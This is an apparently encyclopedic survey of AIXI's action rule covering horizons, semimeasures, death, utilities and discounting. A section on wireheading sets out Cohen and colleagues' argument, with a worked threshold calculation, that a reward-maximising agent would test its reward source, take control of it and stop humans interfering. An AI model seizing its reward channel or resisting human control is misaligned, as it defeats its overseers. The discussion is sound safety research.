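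The past reward $R(h_{<k})$ differs between histories, but this doesn't affect which action the agent chooses, because it only compares actions that follow the same history. New information doesn't change the plan either, because a policy already contains a response to every percept. In the three-step example, the plan at step 1 is to play R, then L twice if the reward is 0 or R twice if it is 1. If the reward is 0, an agent that recalculates at step 2 finds that L is worth 0.8 and R only 0.4, so it plays L as planned.

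Hutter states that, for constant $m$, choosing each action by the sum from $k$ to $m$ gives the policy that maximises $r_1+\cdots+r_m$. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) found that an agent keeps to its plans in every environment if and only if the weights it uses at step $k$ are proportional to those it gave the same rewards at step 1. This condition holds for a fixed lifetime, where each reward up to $m$ always has weight 1 and each later one has weight 0, but not for a window that moves forward with the agent.

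### Why the next reward is not enough

The sum can omit the rewards before step $k$, but it can't also omit those after it and keep only $r_k$. In the chess example, an agent that considered only the next reward would choose nearly all its moves by the tie-breaking rule.

The full sum also affects how the agent plays once it knows how to win. Hutter points out that in a long series of games with a reward of 1 for each win, maximising the sum means winning as many games as possible in as short a time as possible. Suppose 200 moves remain. A careful style that wins every game in 50 moves earns a total reward of 4. A riskier style that finishes each game in 25 moves and wins 70% of them earns an expected $8\times0.7=5.6$, so the agent should choose the riskier style.

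In chess, a move changes the position the agent will face later. A greedy agent can also fail when its actions have no such effect but do determine what it learns. That is why an agent minimising an unknown function can get stuck on the first input it tries, and why L looks better than R to an agent that sees only one step ahead.

Pure sequence prediction has neither feature. Hutter sets it up as follows. A source produces bits $z_1,z_2,\ldots$ that do not depend on the agent's behaviour. The action $a_k$ is a guess at $z_k$, and the reward is 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. There is no further observation, and none is necessary, because the agent can work out the bit from its guess and the reward. Whatever it guesses, it will know the same bits at the next step. The value of a guess is therefore

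$$V_k(h_{<k}a_k)=P(z_k=a_k\mid z_{<k})+\sum_{z_k}P(z_k\mid z_{<k})\,V_{k+1}(z_{1:k})$$

The second term, which covers the future, does not contain $a_k$, so this time it is the constant that drops out. The best guess is therefore the more probable bit, for any $m$. With three possible symbols, a reward of 0 would leave two candidates, so the argument would work only if the agent also observed the correct symbol.

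AIμ starts with a model in which its guesses do not influence the bits and the reward marks a match. AIXI has to learn this, since its mixture includes programs for which it is false. Hutter proved only a weak bound on the errors AIXI makes while learning, and only for a version that looks one step ahead when predicting a deterministic computable sequence. If the shortest program for the sequence is $K$ bits long, this version makes at most on the order of $2^K$ errors, or about a million for $K=20$. Ordinary Solomonoff prediction has a bound proportional to $K$. Hutter suspected that AIXI does too, but had only weak arguments for it.

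### When the agent cannot forget its past rewards

The constant $R$ drops out because the agent's goal is a plain sum. Suppose it has one step left and can choose between a safe action that pays 1 and a gamble that pays 2 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. The gamble has an expected reward of 0.8, so an agent that maximises the sum always plays safe. Now take an agent that only wants its lifetime total to be at least 2:

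| Reward so far | Chance of reaching 2 by playing safe | Chance of reaching 2 by gambling | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | Gamble |
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | Safe |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | Either |

The best action now depends on the reward already earned, which AIXI's bracketed sum omits. Leaving it out would also make replanning disagree with the original plan. With two steps to go and nothing earned, the best plan is to play safe twice, which is certain to reach a total of 2. An agent that counted only future rewards would play safe once, ignore the 1 it had earned, and then gamble to get 2 from the last step alone. Its chance of success would fall from 1 to 0.4.

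The repair is to apply the utility to the whole lifetime total. For a utility function $u$, the recursion starts from

$$V_{m+1}(h_{<m+1}):=u(r_1+\cdots+r_m)$$

instead of 0, and each earlier step averages and maximises without adding any reward. Replanning then agrees with the original plan again, by the same swapping argument as before.

An agent that bases its actions only on the current state of its environment needs an extra quantity to take past rewards into account. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, add a "stock" to the state that tracks the rewards received so far. They used it to train a single agent that could aim for various specific scores in the video game Pong. AIXI would not need a stock, because its history already contains every past reward.

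An agent can also ignore past reward if its goal is an exponential utility, which ranks options by $\frac1\lambda\log\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda X}]$, where $X$ is the total reward. A past reward $R$ multiplies every $e^{\lambda X}$ by the same factor $e^{\lambda R}$, so the order of the options stays the same. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, found that the expected sum and the exponential utilities are the only continuous criteria an agent can optimise exactly by working backwards without tracking past reward. Positive $\lambda$ makes the agent seek risk. With $\lambda=1$, the safe action in the example scores $e\approx2.72$ before taking the logarithm and the gamble scores $0.6+0.4e^2\approx3.56$, so the agent gambles however much it has already earned.

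### Utilities of the whole history

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, go further and let the utility $u$ be any continuous function of the entire history of actions and percepts, so the percepts need not include a reward. Their agent keeps the universal mixture and chooses the policy with the highest expected utility. The usual sum of discounted rewards is a special case. Their framework also covers earlier proposals, such as Laurent Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents, which value surprise. Heinisch, in *Universal agents and utility functions*, had also proposed replacing AIXI's reward with a utility function.

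Continuity means that two histories that share a long enough beginning have nearly the same utility. Wyeth and Hutter prove that this guarantees an optimal policy, and they show that one can fail to exist without it. Suppose an agent with no last step can press a button once for a reward of $1-1/t$, where $t$ is the step at which it presses. It should press at some point, but waiting one more step always gives a larger reward, so no policy is optimal. If the last step is fixed at $m$, the optimal policy is to press at step $m$.

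Part of the motivation is that a user could then specify what the agent should value. According to one cited argument, an agent like AIXI would seek power to secure its rewards, even at the expense of its creators and whatever rewards they chose to give.

### The reward signal and the task behind it

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that this kind of action rule can give an agent a reason to take control of its own reward, which is often called wireheading. The bracket in the rule adds up numbers that arrive in percepts. The designers care about what those numbers are supposed to stand for, but nothing in the formula refers to that. When people give a large reward because they are satisfied with something in the world, the agent has to infer what satisfied them. It may conclude that the sending of the reward itself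 satisfied them, which would give it a reason to control the reward. According to the paper, no observation can refute this conclusion.

Cohen explains the argument with a thought experiment in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that accurately measures how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent's past rewards fit both the "distal" hypothesis, that the reward is the number on the box, and the "proximal" hypothesis, that it is the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by holding a card with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the number on the card, which refutes the distal hypothesis. From then on, the way to maximise the sum of rewards is to keep a high number in front of the camera and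 make sure nobody can interfere.

In the interview, Cohen gives six assumptions behind the conclusion:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a human would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It does not consider the distal hypothesis vastly more plausible than the proximal one from the start.
4. Testing the two hypotheses costs it little.
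5. Its possible actions are rich enough that some way of taking over exists.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a less capable one in any game it is possible to win, including a struggle with humans over resources.

AIXI meets the first two by definition, since it considers every program that fits its history and its expectimax takes account of what each action would reveal. A small calculation shows how the next two interact. Suppose that only a distal and a proximal program remain, that the proximal one is $b$ bits longer, and that nobody intervenes. Doing the intended task pays 0.6 per step under both. Holding up a card with a 1 on it pays 1 under the proximal program and 0.5 under the distal one, because the agent neglects its task for a step. With $n$ steps left, the test gains $0.4n$ if the proximal program is true and loses 0.1 if it is not. The odds against the proximal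 program are $2^b$ to 1, so the test is worthwhile when

$$0.4\,n>0.1\cdot2^b,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad n>2^{b-2}$$

If the proximal program were 7 bits longer, the agent would run the test if more than 32 steps remained, and each additional bit doubles that threshold. With a lifetime of $2^{32}$ steps, the largest Hutter has in mind, the agent would run the test unless the proximal program were at least 34 bits longer.

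For some tasks, the proximal hypothesis could well be that much longer. Cohen's example is an agent that only plays chess. "I get reward for winning" is a far simpler hypothesis than one that involves the planet Earth and a computer simulating the game, so this agent would not bother to test the second. An agent that already needs a detailed model of computers and cameras to do its work can add the proximal hypothesis with little extra length.

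Hutter took a milder view in his 2012 overview. He compared hacking the reward system to taking drugs and thought AIXI would probably not do it, because it would die and lose its long-term reward. But this applies only to tampering that shortens the agent's life, and the agent Cohen describes takes control to protect its reward for as long as possible. Hutter also pointed readers to opposing work by Mark Ring and Orseau. Hibbard (2013) recounts in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that Ring and Orseau gave reinforcement learning agents access to a "delusion box" that could raise their observed reward, and showed that the agents would choose to use it.

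Another reply, which the interviewer attributes to Alex Turner, is that trained agents do not aim for reward. Training uses reward to select among behaviours, and the resulting system need not have reward as a goal or even represent it. Human evolution seems to be an example, since it selected for reproductive success, yet few people pursue that as their goal. Cohen answers that an agent is unlikely to become far better than humans at maximising reward without trying to. An agent that must discover its goal in new situations must also treat some of its observations as evidence about that goal, and it can interfere with those observations. He considers evolution a slow optimiser that can test a trait only in real lives, whereas a learning algorithm can also test behaviours in imagined situations. Turner's point has some force for trained neural networks, because training may not settle their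 goals, but little for AIXI, which maximises reward by definition.

Other replies change the agent so that one of the assumptions fails. An agent that cares only about its next few rewards has a small $n$, so the test is no longer worthwhile. Cohen also suggests shutting the agent in a sealed room with a human operator and letting it count only the rewards it receives before the door opens, so it has no way to take over the outside world. However, this agent can be useful only through what the operator learns. He has also designed a pessimistic agent that judges each plan by the worst outcome under any hypothesis it considers plausible, and so avoids doing anything radically new.

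In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) describe an agent that treats the reward as evidence about an unknown utility function and maximises that function instead of the reward. A constraint on the agent's actions, defined in terms of its beliefs, removes the incentive to wirehead.

Replacing AIXI's reward signal with a utility function of its history, as Wyeth and Hutter do, solves only part of the problem. The function still takes only actions and percepts as input, so an agent that controls its own sensors could produce a high-utility history while the world stayed the same. Cohen similarly expects that a video game agent convinced its goal is the score on the screen would try to interfere with what it sees of the score.

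## When the environment may stop before step m

Several of the derivations above require the probabilities of the next percept to sum to 1, which AIXI's mixture $\xi$ does not guarantee. When they sum to less than 1, the alternating formula and the backward recursion can recommend different actions.

### Where the missing probability comes from

A program that has reproduced the whole history may then halt or run forever without printing another percept. Suppose three programs are consistent with the history, with weights 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and the third will never print again. The total weight is 1/2, but the programs that will print another percept have a combined weight of only 3/8. The conditional probabilities of the next percept therefore add up to 3/4.

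The missing quarter is the semimeasure loss. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, define it for any semimeasure $\nu$ as

$$L_\nu(h_{<k}a_k)=1-\sum_{e_k}\nu(e_k\mid h_{<k}a_k)$$

Wyeth and Hutter point out that no algorithm can determine which programs define proper probability measures. The programs that stop therefore cannot all be recognised and left out of the mixture, so anyone who approximates it by running programs has to include them.

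### The iterative and the recursive value

In the standard formula, the weights belong to complete futures that reach step $m$. A program that stops earlier prints no complete future, so the formula gives no credit for the rewards it pays before it stops. Jan Leike and Hutter examine the consequences in *On the Computability of AIXI*. They call this version of the value iterative. For a policy $p$, which supplies the actions, it is

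$$V^p_\nu(h_{<k})=\sum_{e_{k:m}}[\,r_k+\cdots+r_m\,]\;\nu(e_{k:m}\mid h_{<k}a_{k:m})$$

The recursive value adds each reward as it arrives:

$$W^p_\nu(h_{<k})=\sum_{i=k}^{m}\;\sum_{e_{k:i}}r_i\;\nu(e_{k:i}\mid h_{<k}a_{k:i})$$

Here each reward $r_i$ is weighted by the probability of the percepts up to step $i$, whether or not more percepts follow. The backward recursion computes the value that uses these weights.

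Leike and Hutter's Proposition 19 shows how far apart the two can be. The agent has two actions. Action α pays 1, and then the environment ends. Action β pays a small amount, say 0.1, and the environment continues forever without paying anything more. For $m=2$ the values are:

| First action | Iterative value | Recursive value |
|---|---|---|
| α | 0 | 1 |
| β | 0.1 | 0.1 |

After α there is no second percept, so no complete future contains the reward of 1. An agent that maximises the iterative value therefore chooses β and collects 0.1, although α would have given it 1. The same happens for any positive reward for β, however small, so the agent can lose almost all the available reward. With $m=1$ it would choose α, since the first percept would already complete the future, so the choice is reversed by adding a second step in which there is nothing to earn.

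The gap between the two values is easy to describe for a fixed policy. Each reward $r_i$ counts in both if the environment reaches step $m$, and only in the recursive value if it stops between $i$ and $m$. Hence

$$W^p_\nu-V^p_\nu=\sum_{i=k}^{m-1}\;\sum_{e_{k:i}}r_i\;\nu(e_{k:i}\mid h_{<k}a_{k:i})\;S_i$$

where $S_i$ is the probability, after those percepts, that the environment stops before it produces $e_m$. If $\nu$ is a measure, every $S_i$ is 0 and the values coincide. They also coincide when only one step remains, or when all earlier rewards are 0, as in a single game of chess that ends at step $m$. The distinction therefore does not matter for AIμ in an environment that always returns a percept, but it can matter for AIXI.

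The iterative and recursive values can lead to different choices even if the agent has no influence over its survival. Suppose that each percept has a 10% chance of never arriving. The agent can take a reward of 1 in the next percept and nothing in the one after, or nothing in the next and 1.05 in the one after. The iterative value counts a reward only if both percepts arrive, so the earlier reward is worth 0.81 and the later one $0.81\times1.05\approx0.85$, and the agent waits. The recursive value counts the earlier reward even if the second percept never arrives, so that reward is worth 0.9 while the later one is still worth 0.85, and the agent takes the earlier reward.

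If there is no last step, the iterative value counts only rewards in futures that go on forever. An environment with a 1% chance of stopping at each step has a probability of about 0.00004 of reaching step 1,000, and it eventually stops with probability 1. If the total reward is bounded, every policy in this environment has an iterative value of 0, so the agent has no basis for choosing between policies.

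According to *On the Computability of AIXI*, the iterative definition is used mainly for historical reasons and causes problems only because semimeasures allow the environment to stop early. The recursive definition that the paper offers instead also makes an agent with no last step easier to approximate. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* uses the recursive value as its standard definition. The iterative definition is still in use, however, and a footnote in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* attributes it to the 2024 textbook by Hutter, David Quarel and Elliot Catt. Because both definitions are in use, two papers about "AIXI" may describe agents that act differently.

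The recursion is the safest way to calculate the recursive value by hand. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* also gives a one-line formula, with all the maxima and sums on the left and each reward multiplied by the probability of reaching it. Read literally, this formula counts an early reward once for every percept that might follow. If two percepts were possible at step 2, it would count α's reward of 1 twice. The recursion avoids this because $r_k$ stands outside the maxima and sums for later steps.

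### What Hutter's equivalence theorem covers

In his 2007 paper, Hutter presents the alternating formula as the recursion written out in full, which is correct when $\mu$ is a probability measure. His Theorem 5, on choosing whole policies, covers both forms. He calls the version that scores whole policies "functional", and when he introduces AIXI later in the paper, he adds that "the equivalence of the functional and iterative AI model" holds for every chronological semimeasure, including $\xi$.

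This extension covers the policy form and the alternating formula. It omits the recursion, which it could not include because Proposition 19 is a counterexample.

Even for the two forms it does mention, the extension depends on how one scores a program that stops early. The policy form uses the total reward that each program gives from step $k$ to step $m$, and Hutter's definition of this total assumes a percept at every step. If a program that stops early scores 0, the policy form agrees with the alternating formula, as he says. If it scores the total reward it gave before stopping, the policy form agrees with the recursion instead. In the example from Proposition 19, α scores 0 under the first convention and 1 under the second.

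### Past rewards can change the choice

Rewards from before step $k$ dropped out of the action rule because the probabilities of all complete futures added up to 1. If $R$ is the total reward so far, it contributes $R$ times the probability of reaching step $m$ to the iterative value of the whole lifetime. When that probability depends on the action, so does this contribution, and it can no longer be dropped from the action rule.

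In an example with a lifetime of three steps, the first step gives a reward of 10 whatever the agent does. At the second step, α gives a reward of 2 and the environment then reaches the third step with probability 0.9, while β gives a reward of 1 and the environment is certain to reach the third step. The third step gives a reward of 0.

| Value | α | β | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative, rewards from step 2 | $0.9\times2=1.8$ | 1 | α |
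| Iterative, rewards from step 1 | $0.9\times12=10.8$ | 11 | β |
| Recursive, rewards from step 2 | 2 | 1 | α |
| Recursive, rewards from step 1 | 12 | 11 | α |

In the iterative value, an early stop cancels every reward in the bracket, so an agent that counts its past rewards loses more. The choice switches when the past reward $R$ exceeds 8, because $0.9\,(R+2)$ is then less than $R+1$.

This undermines the earlier result that an agent with a fixed lifetime never finds a reason to abandon its plan. At step 1, an agent that maximises the iterative value plans to choose β at step 2, since 11 is more than 10.8. At step 2, the bracket in the action rule starts from that step, and the agent chooses α even though it has learned nothing unexpected. The recursive value avoids this problem because a reward counts in full once it has arrived. The past therefore adds the same $R$ to both actions,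 and the original argument applies again.

### Death with a reward of zero

The formulas do not specify what a missing percept means. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) says that either the environment ends or the agent dies, and that "nothing hinges on the interpretation". On that view, semimeasures are mainly a technical trick. The remark is fair if the only choice is between those two descriptions, since rewards stop in both. Other interpretations, which assign a value to what might have followed, can change the agent's decisions.

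Martin and colleagues interpret the semimeasure loss at a given step as the probability that the agent dies at that step. If the next percept never comes, the agent's policy has nothing to respond to, and the cycle of action and percept ends.

They prove that, for the recursive value, this is equivalent to a more familiar model of death, in which the environment has one additional percept with a reward of 0. This death percept gets exactly the missing probability and, once it appears, repeats forever. The result is a proper measure, and every policy has the same value as before because the additional futures contribute only zeros after death. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* completes a semimeasure in much the same way, with an end symbol that only further end symbols can follow.

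The equivalence shows that the formula implicitly assigns a reward of exactly 0 to being dead. Whether this is better or worse for the agent than continuing depends on the other rewards. Suppose an agent can end the environment at once or continue for ten steps with a reward of −0.1 each. Continuing is worth −1 and ending is worth 0, so the agent ends it. If we add 1 to every reward the environment gives, continuing is worth 9 and ending is still worth 0, so the agent continues.

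Adding a constant $d$ to every reward doesn't change the ranking of policies in an environment that always returns a percept, because it adds $d\,(m-k+1)$ to the value of every policy. If the environment may stop early, it instead adds $d$ times the expected number of percepts still to come. This number is larger for policies that keep the environment going, so a positive $d$ favours those policies and a negative $d$ favours policies that end it sooner. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant still leaves the ranking unchanged.

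Martin and colleagues prove two theorems about an agent that knows its environment. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that causes certain, immediate death, provided some other action has a value above 0. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Neither theorem covers actions that carry only a risk of death. In the three-step example, the recursive agent accepts a 10% risk of an early end for one extra unit of reward.

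The usual scoring of chess can easily introduce such a preference by accident. If a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, a stopped environment is worth as much as a draw, so an agent in a losing position would prefer that it stop. If the scores are 1, ½ and 0, stopping is as bad as losing.

Negative rewards also reverse the result of Proposition 19. Suppose α gives a reward of −5 and ends the environment, while β gives −0.1 and continues with rewards of 0. For $m=2$, the iterative value of α is 0 because no complete future includes the −5, so α beats β. The recursive value includes the −5, so maximizing it leads to β.

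Martin and colleagues suggest that the reward range might serve as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would try to end itself once it was able to, without anyone having to specify a forbidden condition for it to detect. They concede that an agent seeking its own end is also dangerous, and that designing a safe way for it to do so would be considerably difficult. The proposal also relies on the agent treating the end as worth exactly 0. An agent that predicted further negative rewards after its apparent destruction would have no such incentive.

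### What AIXI comes to believe about its survival

AIXI does not know the true probability of an early end, so it estimates it from the mixture. If the true environment is computable and always returns a percept, this estimate converges to 0 with probability 1. Martin and colleagues show that it converges to 0 even in a computable environment that really can end early.

The agent can learn only from percepts it receives. Suppose two hypotheses start with equal weight and predict the same percepts in the same proportions, but under the first, the dangerous one, the environment also has a 10% chance of stopping before each percept. Every percept that arrives multiplies the odds of the dangerous hypothesis by 0.9, and the agent cannot update on the one event that would raise them, its own death. The dangerous hypothesis's share falls from 50% to about 11% after 20 percepts and about 0.5% after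 50. The agent then estimates the chance of stopping at the next step at about 0.05%, though it may still be 10%.

This reassurance applies only to the actions the agent takes. In another of their examples, one action is always safe and the other amounts to jumping off a cliff. An agent that always takes the safe action never jumps, so it gets no evidence that jumping is harmless. It can become confident that it will go on living while still believing that a jump would kill it. Even after a long history, then, the semimeasure loss in the planning tree may be almost zero along the agent's usual path but still large after an action it has never tried.

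### Normalising the probabilities

A different response is to treat the missing probability as a defect in the predictor and share it out among the percepts that remain possible. Solomonoff's normalisation does this one step at a time:

$$\nu_{\text{norm}}(e_k\mid h_{<k}a_k)=\frac{\nu(e_k\mid h_{<k}a_k)}{\sum_{e}\nu(e\mid h_{<k}a_k)}$$

After normalisation, the probabilities add up to 1, so the iterative and recursive values are equal again. Therefore, neither past rewards nor shifting all rewards by a constant affects the choice of action. In the three-step example, the normalised environment always reaches the last step, and α is better than β by 2 to 1.

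Normalisation divides by a different sum at each node of the tree, so it can change which action is best, unlike the division by a common factor that the action rule can omit.

Normalization also removes the risk of stopping from the model, so an action with a 1% chance of being followed by another percept looks as safe as one with a 100% chance. If no percept can follow, as after α in Proposition 19, the denominator is 0 and the formula is undefined. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* allows an arbitrary choice in this case, such as equal probabilities for all symbols. The agent would then plan for rewards whose probabilities come only from that choice. Wyeth and Hutter find no canonical way to redistribute the lost probability.

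### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter propose a third interpretation. When a program stops printing, the hypothesis may only have run out of predictions while the world continues. The missing probability, or semimeasure loss, then represents complete ignorance about what comes next. They know of no strong argument that this loss tends to match a real chance of death.

On this view, a semimeasure describes a set of probability measures, called a credal set. The set contains every measure that gives each event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does. Informally, each measure distributes the missing probability differently over possible continuations. The agent then needs a rule for choosing actions when these measures give different expected rewards.

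The rule they study uses the Choquet integral, which extends the idea of an expected value to semimeasures. For a quantity $u$ that is never negative, an ordinary expected value equals the area under the curve that shows, for each level $b$, the probability that $u$ is at least $b$. The Choquet integral keeps this formula and puts the semimeasure in it:

$$\int_0^\infty \nu(u\ge b)\,db$$

A future that stops early counts towards $\nu(u\ge b)$ only if $u\ge b$ on every possible continuation. The integral therefore equals the lowest expected value of $u$ under any measure in the credal set, so an agent that maximises it plans for the worst case.

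For example, suppose the possible rewards are 0.2, 0.6, 0.75 and 1, and two steps remain. Action α pays 1. The next percept then arrives with probability ½ and pays 0.6, and with probability ½ the semimeasure predicts nothing. However the future continues, the total will be at least $1+0.2=1.2$, so the probability of reaching any level up to 1.2 is 1. For levels between 1.2 and 1.6 it is ½, and above 1.6 it is 0. The area is $1.2+0.4\times\tfrac12=1.4$. Action β pays 0.75 and then 0.6 with certainty, for a total of 1.35. The treatments of the missing probability disagree about which is better:

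| Treatment | Value of α | Value of β | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative value | $\tfrac12\times1.6=0.8$ | 1.35 | β |
| Death with zero reward (recursive value) | $1+\tfrac12\times0.6=1.3$ | 1.35 | β |
| Ignorance, worst case | 1.4 | 1.35 | α |
| Normalisation | 1.6 | 1.35 | α |

Death and the worst case differ here because the lowest reward a living agent can receive is 0.2, while death gives a reward of 0. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet integral equals the recursive value if rewards are never negative and 0 is a possible reward. The worst continuation then gives a total reward of 0, as death does.

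In the example, subtracting 0.2 from every reward makes both agents choose α. Under both treatments, α is worth $0.8+\tfrac12\times0.4=1.0$ and β is worth 0.95. The shift reverses the choice under the death interpretation but not under the worst-case rule, which is immune to such shifts because the value of the worst possible continuation changes by the same amount as all the others.

Their "perilous" environment illustrates the difference over an unlimited number of steps. Action 1 pays 1 and is safe. Action 2 pays 2, but each time the agent chooses it, there is a probability of ½ that the environment stops without paying. The reward at step $t$ counts with weight $2^{-t}$. Under the recursive value, always choosing action 1 is worth 1, while always choosing action 2 is worth

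$$\sum_{t=1}^\infty 2^{-t}\cdot2^{-t}\cdot2=\tfrac23$$

Action 2 has a higher value under the Choquet integral because the lowest possible reward is 1. In the worst case, the agent receives 1 at every step after the predictions run out, for a total of $\tfrac43$. The supposedly pessimistic agent always takes the perilous action because every reward in its set is better than death.

Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance alone does not justify preparing for the worst. One could equally judge α by the best continuation, which would give a reward of 1 and raise α's value to $0.8+\tfrac12\times2=1.8$. They suggest that a philosophically justified form of normalisation might be a better answer, but they do not have one.

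## Choosing the lifetime m

The action rule needs a last step, but AIXI's definition does not specify which one. Hutter calls this the only significant arbitrariness in the model. He wanted a universal choice that would not need tuning for each problem, and he considered a fixed lifetime, several ways of discounting later rewards, and the limit as the lifetime goes to infinity.

### A known lifetime

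If designers know that the agent will run for exactly $m$ steps, using that $m$ makes the rule maximise the right quantity, and the agent keeps to its plans, as shown earlier. But designers rarely know the number, since how long people are willing to run an agent often depends on how well it performs. A fixed $m$ also makes the agent indifferent to delay, because a reward in the last week of a long life counts as much as the same reward today.

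An agent with a known lifetime behaves differently as the end approaches, because information loses its value when there is little time left to use it. Take the earlier two-program example, with its safe reward of 0.4 and its gamble, but give the program that favours the gamble a share of only 1%. With $n$ steps left, never gambling earns $0.4n$. Gambling once, and then doing whatever the result recommends, earns

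$$0.01\,n+0.99\cdot0.4\,(n-1)$$

which is larger only if $n>66$. An agent that meets this choice with 1,000 steps left tries the gamble at once. If the choice first comes up with 60 steps left, the agent never tries it.

A finite lifetime also allows an extreme version of the bad priors mentioned earlier. According to *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, for every fixed $m$ there is a universal machine that makes all policies equally good. With two possible actions, 0 and 1, this machine reads the first $m$ bits of each program as a mask, flips the agent's action at every step where the mask has a 1, and then runs the rest of the program on the resulting actions. Every mask has the same weight, so every sequence of actions leads to the same mixture of outcomes, and only the tie-breaking rule decides what the agent does. The paper describes the machine as unnatural, since its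 shortest program is longer than $m$ bits. If $m$ is raised without changing the machine, the policies are no longer guaranteed to be equally good.

### A window that moves with the agent

The agent can avoid a fixed last step by always planning $h$ steps ahead, so that at time $k$ the last step it considers is $m_k=k+h-1$. Chess programs often work this way, using a heuristic to score the positions where the search stops.

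*General Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) gives an environment in which such an agent earns nothing. As in the earlier button example, the agent can collect a reward only once, and the reward grows the longer it waits. Collecting at step $k$ gives $1-\frac{1}{k+1}$, or 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and all other rewards are 0. With a window of two steps, the agent at step 1 compares 1/2 now with 2/3 at step 2, so it waits and plans to collect at step 2. At step 2 the window has moved, so it compares 2/3 now with 3/4 at step 3 and waits again. The same happens at every later step, so the agent never collects the reward.

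A longer window doesn't help. With $h=100$ the agent plans to collect the reward 99 steps from now, and after a million steps it still plans to collect it 99 steps later. Only an agent with a window of one step avoids the problem, because it compares a reward of 1/2 now with no reward and takes the 1/2.

With a fixed $m=10$, the last step stays in place, so the agent cashes in at step 10 and receives $10/11\approx0.91$.

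Lattimore and Hutter remark that serious failures of this kind seem rare in game-playing programs, presumably because few strategic games reward waiting in this way. Someone who tests a moving-window planner only on strategic games could easily miss the fault.

### When replanning stays consistent

All these options fit one scheme. At step $k$ the agent gives the reward of step $t$ a weight $d^k_t$ and maximises the expected value of

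$$\sum_{t\ge k}d^k_t\,r_t$$

For a moving window, the weight is 1 from $k$ to $k+h-1$ and 0 afterwards. An agent that keeps to its plans in every environment is called time-consistent. In symbols, Lattimore and Hutter's condition for this, mentioned earlier, is that the weights at step $k$ are a positive multiple $\alpha_k$ of those at step 1:

$$d^k_t=\alpha_k\,d^1_t\qquad\text{for all }t\ge k$$

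Multiplying all weights by the same positive number leaves the order of the policies unchanged, which proves one direction. For the other direction, suppose that for two future steps, the ratio of the later step's weight to the earlier step's weight is different when the agent is at step 1 than when it is at step $k$. If the agent can choose between a reward of $r$ at the earlier step and a reward of 1 at the later one, with $r$ between the two ratios, it prefers one option at step 1 and the other at step $k$. For example, with a window of two steps, step 3 has no weight when the agent is at step 1 but as much weight as step 2 when the agent reaches step 2.

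People's choices show similar reversals. Many prefer \$50 in three years and three weeks to \$20 in three years, but also prefer \$20 now to \$50 in three weeks. Hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward $n$ weeks away a weight such as $1/(1+n)$, reproduces this. Under that weight, \$20 now is worth \$20 and \$50 in three weeks is worth \$12.50. When both payments are three years further away, the \$20 is worth about \$0.13 and the \$50 about \$0.31. A person who planned to wait for the larger sum therefore changes their mind when the time comes, although they have learned nothing new.

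If the weight of a reward depends only on how far away it is, consistency requires geometric discounting, in which each additional step of delay reduces the weight by the same factor. Robert Strotz showed this in 1955 for continuous time. If the weight may also depend on the date, any list of weights $d_1,d_2,\ldots$ is consistent as long as the agent uses the same list throughout its life.

Small departures from consistency do little harm. Lattimore and Hutter bound the loss, measured by the weights of step 1, by adding up how much the weights change from each step to the next. The bound covers the important practical case of an agent that has a consistent, summable list of weights but can search only $N$ steps ahead. Its loss is at most roughly the sum of the weights from step $N$ to step $2N$. With weights of $0.95^t$, which add up to 19, this limit is about 0.1 for $N=100$ but more than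 4 for $N=10$. A plain moving window has no such guarantee, because a reward just beyond the window's edge goes from weight 0 to weight 1 in a single step.

An agent that knows its weights will change can treat its later selves as other players in a game. In the cash-in example with a window of two, there are two stable policies, which are to cash in at any odd step or to cash in at any even step. They are stable because the agent does better by waiting if it expects its next self to cash in, and by cashing in now if it expects its next self to wait. The even policy earns 2/3 and the odd one 1/2, so the first self would choose the even one. In general, nothing guarantees that the selves will settle on the same policy, and Lattimore and Hutter count this as another reason to use consistent weights.

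### Geometric discounting and the effective horizon

Geometric discounting gives the reward at step $t$ the weight $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. One justification assumes that the agent dies with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step and that nothing counts after death. This has the same effect as giving zero reward after an early end, but the weights account for the possible end instead of the environment. Geometric weights are time-consistent, and their sum is finite, so the agent needs no last step.

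In the cash-in example, this agent eventually stops waiting. Waiting from step $t$ to step $t+1$ raises the discounted payoff only if $(t+1)^2<1/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.95$, the agent cashes in at step 4 for 0.8. With $\gamma=0.999$, it waits until step 31 and gets about 0.97.

The last step has disappeared from the formula, but the agent still has a time scale. To measure it, write $\gamma_t$ for the weight of step $t$ in any consistent list and $\Gamma_k=\gamma_k+\gamma_{k+1}+\cdots$ for all the weight from step $k$ onwards. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, defines the effective horizon as the number of steps after which at most half of this weight remains:

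$$h^{\text{eff}}_k=\min\{\,h\ge0:\;\Gamma_{k+h}\le\tfrac12\Gamma_k\,\}$$

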